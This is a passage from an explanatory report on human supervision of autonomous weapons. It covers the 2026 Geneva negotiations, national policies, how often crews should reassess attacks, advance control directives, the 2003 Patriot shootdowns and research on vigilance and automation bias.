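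The United States would not make intervening in a weapon's operation or deactivating it compulsory, because it considers these steps not always feasible. In its view, the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. The United States also wanted to replace "in a timely manner" in the measure on deactivation with wording from the CCW's protocol on mines, so that forces would neutralise a weapon, where feasible, once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated". By itself, that test would leave the munitions over the valley running while there might still be rocket launchers to find. The refugees would have to rely on the separate measure on cancelling engagements.

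At six o'clock the Chair closed the meeting, observing that on these paragraphs "we are not in a very comfortable position".

### What the Group adopted

The Chair presented a revised draft on 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters because some delegations would not accept "shall" and a weaker verb might have diluted existing obligations. He had also rewritten the provisions on the human role after talks the previous evening, and he left further work on them to another informal session that night, so no public transcript covers the last stage of the negotiations.

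The report's paragraph numbers changed between drafts, which makes commentary on it easy to misread. In the July draft, paragraph 36 concerned the human role. In the revised draft of 3 September, it concerned the factors that affect that role, and the list of measures was in paragraph 37. The list had apparently moved again by 4 September, when Turkey referred to a measure on mission parameters as 36D, although the Chair had called it 37D the day before.

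A few hours before the text was adopted, Turkey put its understanding of it on record. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the measure on mission parameters did not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously, including to navigate and protect itself, within limits that a human had authorised beforehand. Turkey understood "must" in the text to mean only what each state's existing obligations required. This statement does not change what the other governments accepted, but it would make it difficult to argue later that Turkey had agreed to continuous supervision.

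The Group adopted the report that night by consensus. The next day, the Dutch foreign minister announced an agreement among 128 states, though the text was still not public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Chair presented the report to the preparatory meeting the following week and said that it required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, specified how people exercise them, and set out relevant measures.

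According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, the adopted measures include operating the weapons under responsible human command and control, and placing suitable limits on the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area. States should also have safeguards against automation bias and, as far as feasible, make it possible to stop or neutralise the weapon.

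The measure on stopping the weapon is now qualified by "as far as feasible", which was not in the December text. The United States had asked for such a qualification, and the phrase is much closer to its wording than to Ireland's, which called for a capacity "throughout the operation". The summary does not mention a limit on the number of engagements, which in August the Chair had proposed deleting. Norway had wanted to keep the limit because a weapon that needs new authorisation after a certain number of strikes has to involve a human again. The limit would have been one of the few practical ways to require reassessment without continuous monitoring.

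Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations. Its delegate complained that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC criticised the Group for failing to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions and merely confirming general principles. That criticism fairly describes the provisions on supervision. They still contain the principle that humans exercise judgement and a list of useful measures, but an army could accept both without assigning anybody to watch the weapon.

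### Two more years of talks

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. It endorsed the elements in the September report and gave the Group two more years to turn them into an instrument. 日本時事新聞 set out the proposals and the decision:

| | What the Group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
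| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The decision avoids the word "negotiate". The Group is to draw up the instrument by consensus, specifying how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. It is also to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The new mandate goes a little further than the previous one, under which the Group could only formulate elements of an instrument. The next session begins on 1 March 2027.

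JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected, but the explanation fits the two countries' positions. The United States had argued in a working paper that non-binding guidance would be easier to update and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions.

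Such objections carry great weight because the Group works by consensus, so any member can block a text. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Even if the Group recommends a protocol in 2028, the protocol will bind only the states that join it, and several of those most likely to use autonomous weapons may not.

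A binding instrument could still help supervisors. If it contained something like the Irish clause, states that joined would have to give their crews a working means of acting on what they see. Until then, operators' and supervisors' legal duties come from the existing rules on attacks and from the orders of their own armed forces.

### National rules

The best-known national rules are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version, which CNAS annotated, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive treats supervised weapons as a separate category, in which operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it does not require a human to supervise every autonomous weapon.

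Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised weapons, such as those that defend crewed ships and bases against fast or massed attacks, which gives developers a reason to build them. It also requires all autonomous weapons to be designed to complete engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or get further input from its operator. Getting that input is a limited form of reassessment, though the weapon has to detect the problem and request the input.

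The directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. In Pakistan's terms, it requires care from these individuals and leaves capacity to the people who design and approve the weapon. An American operator of an unsupervised weapon has a duty of care under the directive but may have no means of intervening.

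British policy is more general. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement on artificial intelligence calls for human involvement suited to the context in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Real-time supervision can provide this, as can setting the weapon's operating limits in advance. The British delegate took the same approach in Geneva, where she asked the Group not to focus too narrowly on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life. The policy leaves it to the people who assess the context to decide whether a unit must watch its weapon constantly, or at all.

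Russia has given other governments very little detail. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that human control over the functioning of these weapons is an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but that each state should decide its "specific forms and methods". The statement does not specify whether a Russian operator has to watch the weapon or be able to stop it, though Russian forces may have detailed unpublished instructions. Japan has been more definite, telling the United Nations in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons with no human involvement at all, according to 日本時事新聞. That commitment does not specify how long the involvement has to last, so a decision to activate the weapon might be enough.

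These documents differ in whom they bind. The American directive is an internal instruction rather than a statute, but it binds the department's personnel and includes a duty for individual users. The British statement guides the ministry, so a soldier's duty to watch a particular weapon has to come from orders, training or rules of engagement. The Russian and Japanese statements describe government positions and impose no duties on individual soldiers. The Geneva report is not binding even on states. For most supervisors, then, the instruction to keep watching the weapon will come from a superior officer, and its content may depend on what supervision that officer thinks the weapon needs.

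## Reassessing an attack while the weapon is operating

An officer who orders a crew to keep checking an attack has to tell them what to look at, how often, and what to do if something changes. Published rules give little help. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac found in 2021 that states had yet to take detailed positions on how far ahead of a strike people may assess its legality, how long they may rely on that assessment once the weapon is running, and when they must make another. The dominant view was that the less predictable the surroundings, and the more likely civilians are to be there, the closer the assessment must come to the use of force. The Geneva Group's chair summed this up in 2020 as a need for human judgement to be "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack", which could mean ten seconds or a day. A later chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations which factors should decide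 the amount and timing of human judgement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil society bulletin on the talks.

### What the supervisor checks

A reassessment compares the current situation with the assumptions on which the commander approved the attack, so someone has to tell the supervisor what those assumptions were. In the valley example, a crew's loitering munitions are searching for rocket launchers from noon until four. The commander may have made four assumptions, any of which could become false while the others remain true. These are that the munitions would stay inside the valley, that anything matching the profile would be a launcher, that only one farming family lived there, and that the launchers threatened a town.

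| What to check | A change that should trigger a reassessment | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's position and state | A munition drifts towards the edge of its area, or its camera fails | Cancel that munition's mission |
| The target | An object that matched the profile turns out to be a logging truck | Cancel the strike, and suspend the rest if the profile is at fault |
| Civilians nearby | Refugees enter the southern end of the valley | Suspend, then perhaps narrow the search to the northern end |
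| The military value of a strike | The launchers run out of rockets, or the two sides agree a ceasefire | Weigh the expected civilian harm again, or cancel |

The supervisor is badly placed to judge the target's military value. Refugees may show up on a video feed, but only headquarters is likely to know that the launchers have no rockets left, so the commander has to pass this on without waiting for the crew to ask. Military value can also fall because the attack is going well. If six launchers threatened the town at noon and only one is left by three o'clock, destroying it may be worth more or less than destroying the first was, and a civilian risk that was acceptable at noon may no longer be.

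A crew reassessing an attack can continue, narrow, suspend or cancel it. Deciding to continue requires the same information as deciding to stop. The crew can narrow the attack by redrawing the area, dropping a type of target or setting an earlier end time. Suspending the attack keeps the weapon from striking while someone finds out more. A mistaken suspension is usually the easiest error to correct, although a drone with twenty minutes of fuel left can't wait long.

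When a crew starts again after a pause, it can be hard to tell whether they are resuming the old attack or beginning a new one. Boulanin and colleagues think this has legal consequences, since a new attack presumably requires a new assessment and a suspended one may not. They raise the same problem about a user who alters the target profile partway through. A commander would be unwise to rely on this classification. A crew that stopped because of refugees, for example, needs to know where the refugees went before starting again, whether or not that counts as a new attack.

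### By the clock, by event or by number of strikes

Checking at fixed intervals, say every ten minutes, is easy to teach and audit, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that something is wrong. But refugees who walk into the valley two minutes after a check will be there for eight minutes before anybody looks, and most of the other checks will find nothing new.

A crew can instead check after specific events, such as movement at the mouth of the valley, a change in the weather that affects the munitions' sensors, a drop in the software's confidence in its matches, a report from a neighbouring unit, or a strike. This catches sudden changes quickly if somebody thought to list them and a sensor can detect them. When there is no alarm, the crew may not know whether the valley is empty or the camera has failed.

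A limit on the number of engagements can also make the weapon stop until a person authorises more, which is why Norway wanted to keep such a limit in the Geneva text. Strikes change the situation that the commander assessed. Survivors scatter, neighbours come to help the wounded, and the remaining launchers drive away. A pause after every second strike makes someone reassess the situation and caps the number of times the weapon can repeat an error. But the count doesn't depend on civilians' movements. If the munitions find no target until three o'clock, nobody has to check anything between noon and three, even though the refugees entered the valley at two.

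These methods fail in different circumstances, so a sensible order would combine them, with alarms for changes that sensors can detect, checks at regular intervals for changes they miss, and a stop after a small number of strikes. The order still has to specify the interval between checks.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

The following is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that civilians enter the valley at random, at an average rate of r entries per hour, and that the commander's assessment was correct at noon but is out of date as soon as anyone enters. The chance that nobody has entered after t hours is e^(−rt), where e is a constant of about 2.718. The chance that the assessment is out of date is therefore

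1 − e^(−rt)

With r = 0.5, or one entry every two hours on average, the chance of at least one entry is about 22% after 30 minutes and 86% after four hours. To keep it under 5%, the crew must check about every 6 minutes.

| Average rate of entry (invented) | Chance the assessment is out of date after 30 minutes | Interval that keeps the chance at about 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | 0.5% | 5 hours |
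| Once in 10 hours | 5% | 30 minutes |
| Once in 2 hours | 22% | 6 minutes |
| Twice an hour | 63% | 90 seconds |
| Ten times an hour | 99% | 18 seconds |

At ten entries an hour, periodic checks are hopeless. Somebody has to watch all the time, or the commander has to choose another weapon.

More frequent checks shorten the time that civilians who enter the valley go unnoticed. This time averages 15 minutes with checks every half hour and 3 minutes with checks every six minutes. If it takes two minutes to get fresh images, study them and send an order to the munitions, the crew must start a new check every four minutes to stay under 5%.

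A working alarm lets the crew check much less often. Suppose a sensor at the mouth of the valley detects nine entries out of ten. The rate of undetected entries falls from 0.5 to 0.05 an hour, so the crew can make scheduled checks about once an hour with the same 5% risk. This assumes that the sensor misses people at random. In thick fog it may miss everyone, and the crew would then need to check every six minutes again but would not know it.

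The model leaves out a good deal:

- Civilians rarely move at random. They travel in groups, at particular times of day, and often because of the fighting, so the munitions' first strike may itself send people into the valley or out of it.
- It treats one shepherd at the far end of the valley like a crowd beside a launcher, though only the crowd may make a strike unlawful.
- Civilians also leave, and some may have been there at noon without the commander knowing.
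- The assessment can go out of date for reasons unrelated to civilians, such as a ceasefire.
- Every check is assumed to find whatever is there.

The crew would also have to estimate r, perhaps from a few days of drone footage, and the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. No rule of IHL makes 5% an acceptable risk, either. Still, a commander who orders hourly checks beside a busy road should be able to explain what rate of traffic would make that interval reasonable.

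### What limits can do instead

Armed forces can also reduce the need for checks by restricting the weapon before they activate it. Governments have endorsed this idea since at least 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Geneva Group's report that year called for states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

A time limit reduces the chance that an assessment goes out of date before the weapon strikes. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states objected to a general duty of active supervision because it could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. A time limit answers this objection, because a missile that hits its target a minute after launch leaves little time for circumstances to change. In the invented valley, the chance that a civilian enters in that minute is about 0.8%.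 The same argument doesn't apply to loitering munitions that search for four hours. Cutting their mission to half an hour would help a lot, but would still leave the chance at 22%. A time limit also can't correct an assessment that was already wrong at noon.

A smaller area usually has fewer ways in and less ground for the crew to watch. The limit fails if a main road runs through the area. It can also endanger the civilians it is meant to protect if people start to treat presence in the area as evidence against whoever is there. Boulanin and colleagues describe how some states presume that any person or object inside a defined zone of heavy fighting, sometimes called a kill box, is a legitimate target. Other states and campaign groups dispute this. If the crew treated the valley that way, the refugees would become targets by walking into it.

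Limits on target type work best for objects that are military by nature, because other objects, such as the requisitioned truck or a school used as a temporary headquarters, can become civilian again. The states and experts whom SIPRI consulted also thought that technical indicators, the features a weapon's software uses to identify targets, were more reliable for objects such as military bases. But a limit on target type does not protect bystanders, because a tank still fits the permitted type when a family is sheltering behind it.

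A cap on engagements limits the total damage without making any single strike safer. How low the cap should be in a town may depend on an unsettled point of law. Additional Protocol I forbids attackers from treating several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one objective. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether this bars an autonomous weapon from moving from one such target to the next without its user's authorisation. If so, the cap in a town would be one target at a time. Alternatively, the weapon could attack several if they formed part of a larger, coherent objective.

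When a ship's gun fires at missiles over open sea, all of these limits work at once and can replace most reassessment during the engagement, though the crew should still check air and sea traffic between engagements. The valley is too big and the mission there too long for limits to replace most reassessment, but they would let the crew check less often.

### Advance control directives

A commander who can foresee that refugees may arrive can also decide in advance what the munitions should do if that happens. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a formal procedure for this, called an advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. An advance control directive would record how a weapon should behave during periods when people cannot usefully intervene, whether because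 it acts too fast, because it acts too slowly for anyone to keep concentrating, or because there are too many weapons to follow at once.

The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing fast engagements and speeding up slow ones so that people can consider each decision at a human pace. They would use these rehearsals to set the weapon's options and the conditions that trigger them. The directive would describe the weapon and its vulnerabilities, the expected terrain and weather, the authorised missions, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also allocate responsibility between manufacturer and commander and cover safety, damaged weapons and record-keeping. During the mission, the weapon would compare what it senses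 with the scenarios in the directive, act accordingly, and send its records to the commander once communications resume.

Good scenarios are hard to devise. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, catalogues realistic situations in which forces might use autonomous weapons for targeting, and planners could start with it.

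The proposal is attractive because people reason better when no missile is in the air, and because a signed document makes it harder for a commander to claim later that nobody had thought about civilians. Devitt argues that an autonomous weapon should have a directive if it is justified, but doesn't argue that any particular weapon is. Devitt leaves the directive's legal form to others.

Devitt points out that advance care directives in medicine have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but there is a lot of evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even long conversations rarely cover the combination of illnesses and treatments that arises. War is similarly unpredictable. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

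Devitt answers that machines, unlike people, can be restricted to a few functions that commanders can plan for, and will not deviate from the agreement. That is reassuring when the plan is right, but if the plan is wrong, a machine that cannot deviate from it will keep carrying it out, whereas a soldier might hesitate.

The medical comparison also fails on the point that matters most for supervision. Doctors and relatives read a care directive at the patient's bedside and use it to guide a decision they are making that day. The directive informs their check of the patient's condition but does not replace it. When a munition carries out a control directive alone, nobody is in the doctor's position. Unlike a patient, a commander who plans badly mostly endangers other people. Devitt accepts that commanders risk less than patients do, but notes that they may face legal responsibility and lasting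 distress over harm they authorised.

Suppose the crew's commander had written a directive for the valley requiring a munition to break off its attack if it detected any group of people on foot. This blunt rule would let some launchers escape, but it would not require software to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, which many states and experts think no machine can do. If the munition had a good camera, the rule might protect the refugees better than a check every six minutes. It would be useless for a munition like the Harpy, which detects only radar signals and so could not detect the refugees.

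Suppose the two sides agree a ceasefire at half past two. No sensor on the munition will detect that. Or suppose villagers opened a clinic last week in a barn that the planners' map shows as empty, and a launcher parks beside it. The directive may contain a rule about clinics, but the munition can't apply it because it has no data showing that the barn is a clinic.

A directive can replace a check if the commander foresaw the change, the weapon can detect it, and the right response requires no new judgement. For other changes, the commander needs either a person who is still checking or limits so tight that the change is very unlikely to matter. Devitt's list of contents allows for such a person, since it includes subordinates near the weapon who watch what it does and intervene as appropriate. The directive would also help them, because it is the written list of assumptions that a supervisor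 needs to reassess the attack properly.

### Between missions

A new batch of munitions may behave differently from the last one even if it looks the same. What a weapon can recognise depends on the type and volume of data its developers used and on design decisions that, according to Boulanin and colleagues, outsiders may find hard to trace. Under the GGE on LAWS draft as of December 2025, states should review any modification that significantly changes how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects.

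It is hard to know which modifications are significant. Even a seemingly trivial change, such as to the way a camera compresses its images, could alter what the software classifies as a launcher. It is safer to run the new version on recordings from earlier missions and compare its results with the old version's before deciding whether it needs a full legal review. Much will depend on each state's diligence, because these reviews are national procedures with no international oversight or agreed standards. Turkey said in September that each state would conduct the reviews in accordance with its own obligations, according to the United Nations transcript.

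Moving a weapon can matter as much as changing its software. A target profile that reliably identified launchers in a desert may also match farm machinery at harvest time. The December draft therefore included tests in realistic simulations of the places where forces would use the weapon. The crew also needs a new estimate of how often civilians pass through, since an interval between reassessments that was safe in the desert may be far too long among farms.

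The same GGE on LAWS draft was firmer on faults. It said that states "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. That threshold is too high for reassessment. If a munition selects a tractor and the supervisor stops it in time, there may be no violation to report, but the next crew still needs to know about the error. Armed forces should also collect reports of near misses, as airlines do.

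Commanders should also respond more widely to a weapon's errors than to a person's. When a tired gunner mistakes a tractor for a launcher, his commander can relieve him and keep the other gunners at work. A software error is probably present in every munition running the same version, including those already in flight elsewhere, so a commander who learns that a munition has made this mistake should suspend them all until someone finds the cause. If engineers then correct the software, any advance control directive written for the old version needs to be rehearsed again, because the commander approved it after watching the old version operate.

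## Keeping supervisors attentive

Suppose the crew watching the valley have orders to check it every six minutes from noon until four. When the refugees arrive at two o'clock, the crew will have made about 20 of their 40 checks and found nothing wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when radar operators started missing signals on long watches, and have found that people are bad at it.

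### Why attention declines

Psychologists call the fall in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of it in 1948. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that the decline was clear after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to be more attentive had no effect. This suggests that a duty that amounts to an order to stay alert may do little. The decline usually appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

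A more recent experiment used a display closer to a supervisor's. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021), participants watched coloured dots move along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen. Most dots turned away before they reached it, but if a dot of the relevant colour kept going, participants had to press a button before it hit. In one version of the task half of the relevant dots needed a response, and in the other only 6% did. Each version lasted about 30 minutes.

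When targets were common, participants missed 29% in the first two minutes and only about 17% later. When targets were rare, the miss rate rose from 40% to as much as 76%. Each two-minute block of the rare version contained only two targets, so the figure for any single block is rough, but the trend was clear and reactions also slowed. Both versions took equally long, so time at the screen alone can't explain the difference.

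Researchers disagree about what goes wrong. Many use signal detection theory, which assumes that each look at the screen gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that the observer reports a target when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence with and without a target, measured in standard deviations. In the invented example below, each of three changes cuts detections from 84% to about 50%.

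| State of the observer | Targets reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch (d′ = 2, threshold at 1) | 84% | 16% |
| Wants more evidence before reporting (threshold rises to 2) | 50% | 2% |
| Can no longer tell targets apart so well (d′ falls to 1) | 50% | 16% |
| Looks away 40% of the time | 50% | 10% |

Klein and Feltmate report that studies often find a raised threshold for responding. Losses of sensitivity are more disputed, because a raised threshold can look like one when observers make almost no false alarms to begin with. Klein and Feltmate expect several explanations to be true at once. The threshold may rise because people start a watch expecting more targets than there are, then respond less often as they learn how rare targets are. An analysis of 30 published studies supported that explanation.

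A supervisor who has seen a weapon choose correctly several hundred times will probably want stronger evidence before stopping it. This is almost reasonable, but it makes a rare bad strike easier to miss.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A supervisor can also watch the screen closely without understanding the situation. People who do a task by hand learn what is going on as they do it, because each step depends on the one before. When a machine does the steps, the supervisor sees only the results. If a result looks odd, the supervisor has to work out how the machine reached it, often in very little time.

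At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path fitted the computer's criteria for such a missile.

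The battery crew's main check was identification friend or foe (IFF), an automatic system in which a friendly aircraft answers a coded radio challenge. They sent the challenge and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so its pilot and navigator did not know about it. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery crew also could not see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

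The operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to FlightGlobal, they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the misclassification to the Tornado's destruction, which includes the missile's flight. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

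The inquiry did not list inattention among its eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria were too broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The rules of engagement did not do enough to protect friendly aircraft. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. The remaining factors were the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the Tornado's faulty IFF, the routes for returning aircraft, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. A separate US Central Command investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

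On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home. The military investigation found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures. But according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the public summary didn't explain the misidentification or give further detail about the procedures. Its release took more than 20 months because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings, according to a news report that the AI Incident Database reprints. Without knowing how much time the operators had or what they could have checked, outsiders can't judge whether the operators had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

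The Tornado case is the more useful of the two for thinking about supervision. The battery's crew were awake, looked at the right screen, made the check they could make and followed their rules, so a stricter duty to pay attention would not have saved the aircraft. The crew launched the missile themselves, which puts the battery at about level 3 on the scale of human control, where a person must approve each attack. At level 4, the same misclassification would have led to a launch unless someone found a reason to stop it within that minute.

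### Trusting the machine too much

The Patriot crews' training encouraged automation bias. People try to limit mental effort, and accepting a machine's answer is easier than examining the evidence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. They also describe "moral buffering", in which people leave a decision to a machine partly to spare themselves guilt if it goes wrong.

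*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. It recruited roughly 1,000 adults from the general public in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied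 whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know.

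But counting changed answers treats someone who rightly took good advice the same as someone misled by bad advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a better measure. It takes the cases where the user and the AI initially disagree and the AI is wrong, and counts how often the user switches to the AI's answer.

### Experiments with military personnel

Kahn and colleagues ran the same aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice and the public in 9%. About half of the advice was wrong, so when it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting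 for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. Based on the arithmetic, this figure appears to be misleading as evidence of severe distrust.

Four of the nine versions of each round included AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received advice about 524 times. The paper describes its analysis as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it counts 516 rounds, nearly all of those with advice. Many of the "rejections" therefore probably came from cadets who had no reason to change a correct first answer.

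Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also got 77% correct when practicing the task, compared with 52% for the public, and took the test three years later.

Other work with military personnel also casts doubt on blind deference:

- Two experiments tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reprints. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, one of the three researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians were at risk.
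- Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 short video clips each and asked them to shoot only at people with hostile intent. Labels that imitated AI software made no detectable difference to their decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.
- Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two US war colleges and found that their trust depended on what the AI was for, how precise it was and who oversaw it. This was a study of attitudes, not performance.

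Trained personnel in these studies did not simply obey the machine, but the groups treated it differently. The Israelis trusted it less than they trusted human analysts, the West Point cadets treated the two about equally, and the Australians seem to have ignored it. The Israeli result is still compatible with automation bias, since people can prefer human advice and still accept too much of the machine's.

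Studies of trained personnel are more relevant to supervisors than studies of the public, which dominate the wider research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, criticises the field for depending on lay users and online workers. But even the military experiments probably overstate how well people would perform on watch, because their conditions differed from those of supervision. They lasted minutes, not hours. The West Point cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a Patriot operator sees the computer's classification first. The machines also made mistakes often, whereas a weapon that was wrong half the time would not be put into service.

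Most importantly, Kahn and colleagues could test only errors of commission. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon typically fails by omission, because the weapon attacks unless that person acts.

### When approval becomes a formality

Critics argue that human approval can become a formality that makes a machine's decision look like a human one. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft contends that people cannot verify enough targets to carry out 1,000 strikes a day. It cites 972 Magazine's report that Israeli officers spent only a few seconds approving each target from Lavender, a program that listed suspected fighters in Gaza.

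Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators approved targets in seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, the operators may have been less hasty than critics believe, but operators who carefully apply a bad standard still approve bad targets. Shereshevsky argues more generally that scholars have repeated the rubber-stamp claim so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without proper testing.

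Part of the dispute is about staffing. If checking a target takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, or about 21 people working one eight-hour shift each. If it takes ten hours, the same work requires 1,250 people. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in a US Army corps, using AI, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army could assign some of the people this frees to check the AI's work. If it uses all of them to go faster instead, training and good design won't give the remaining 20 enough time to think.

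### Which remedies work

The strongest evidence is for shorter turns at the screen. In one experiment described by Klein and Feltmate, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Two people who swap every 20 or 30 minutes could cover the four hours in the valley. The risk is in the handover, since a supervisor who starts at two o'clock without a briefing may not know that the valley was empty at noon.

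Inserted test events, such as images of imaginary refugees, should help because they make targets more common, which kept people alert in the experiment with the moving dots, and allow feedback, which helped Mackworth's participants. But Klein and Feltmate also describe a 1969 experiment in which more frequent targets increased false alarms along with detections. A false alarm in the valley causes a few minutes' delay, while in missile defence it could let a missile through. Crews might also dismiss a real warning as another test. None of these experiments inserted false events into real military work, so we can only guess how much test events would help weapon crews.

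The Tornado inquiry makes a good case for training on system failures, and the West Point results are consistent with that but don't prove it. The Australian experiment suggests that a general warning isn't enough. The researchers had told the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and the cadets may have responded by ignoring the correct ones too. Crews need to see the particular mistakes their weapon makes and when it makes them, such as when an aircraft is descending without a working IFF.

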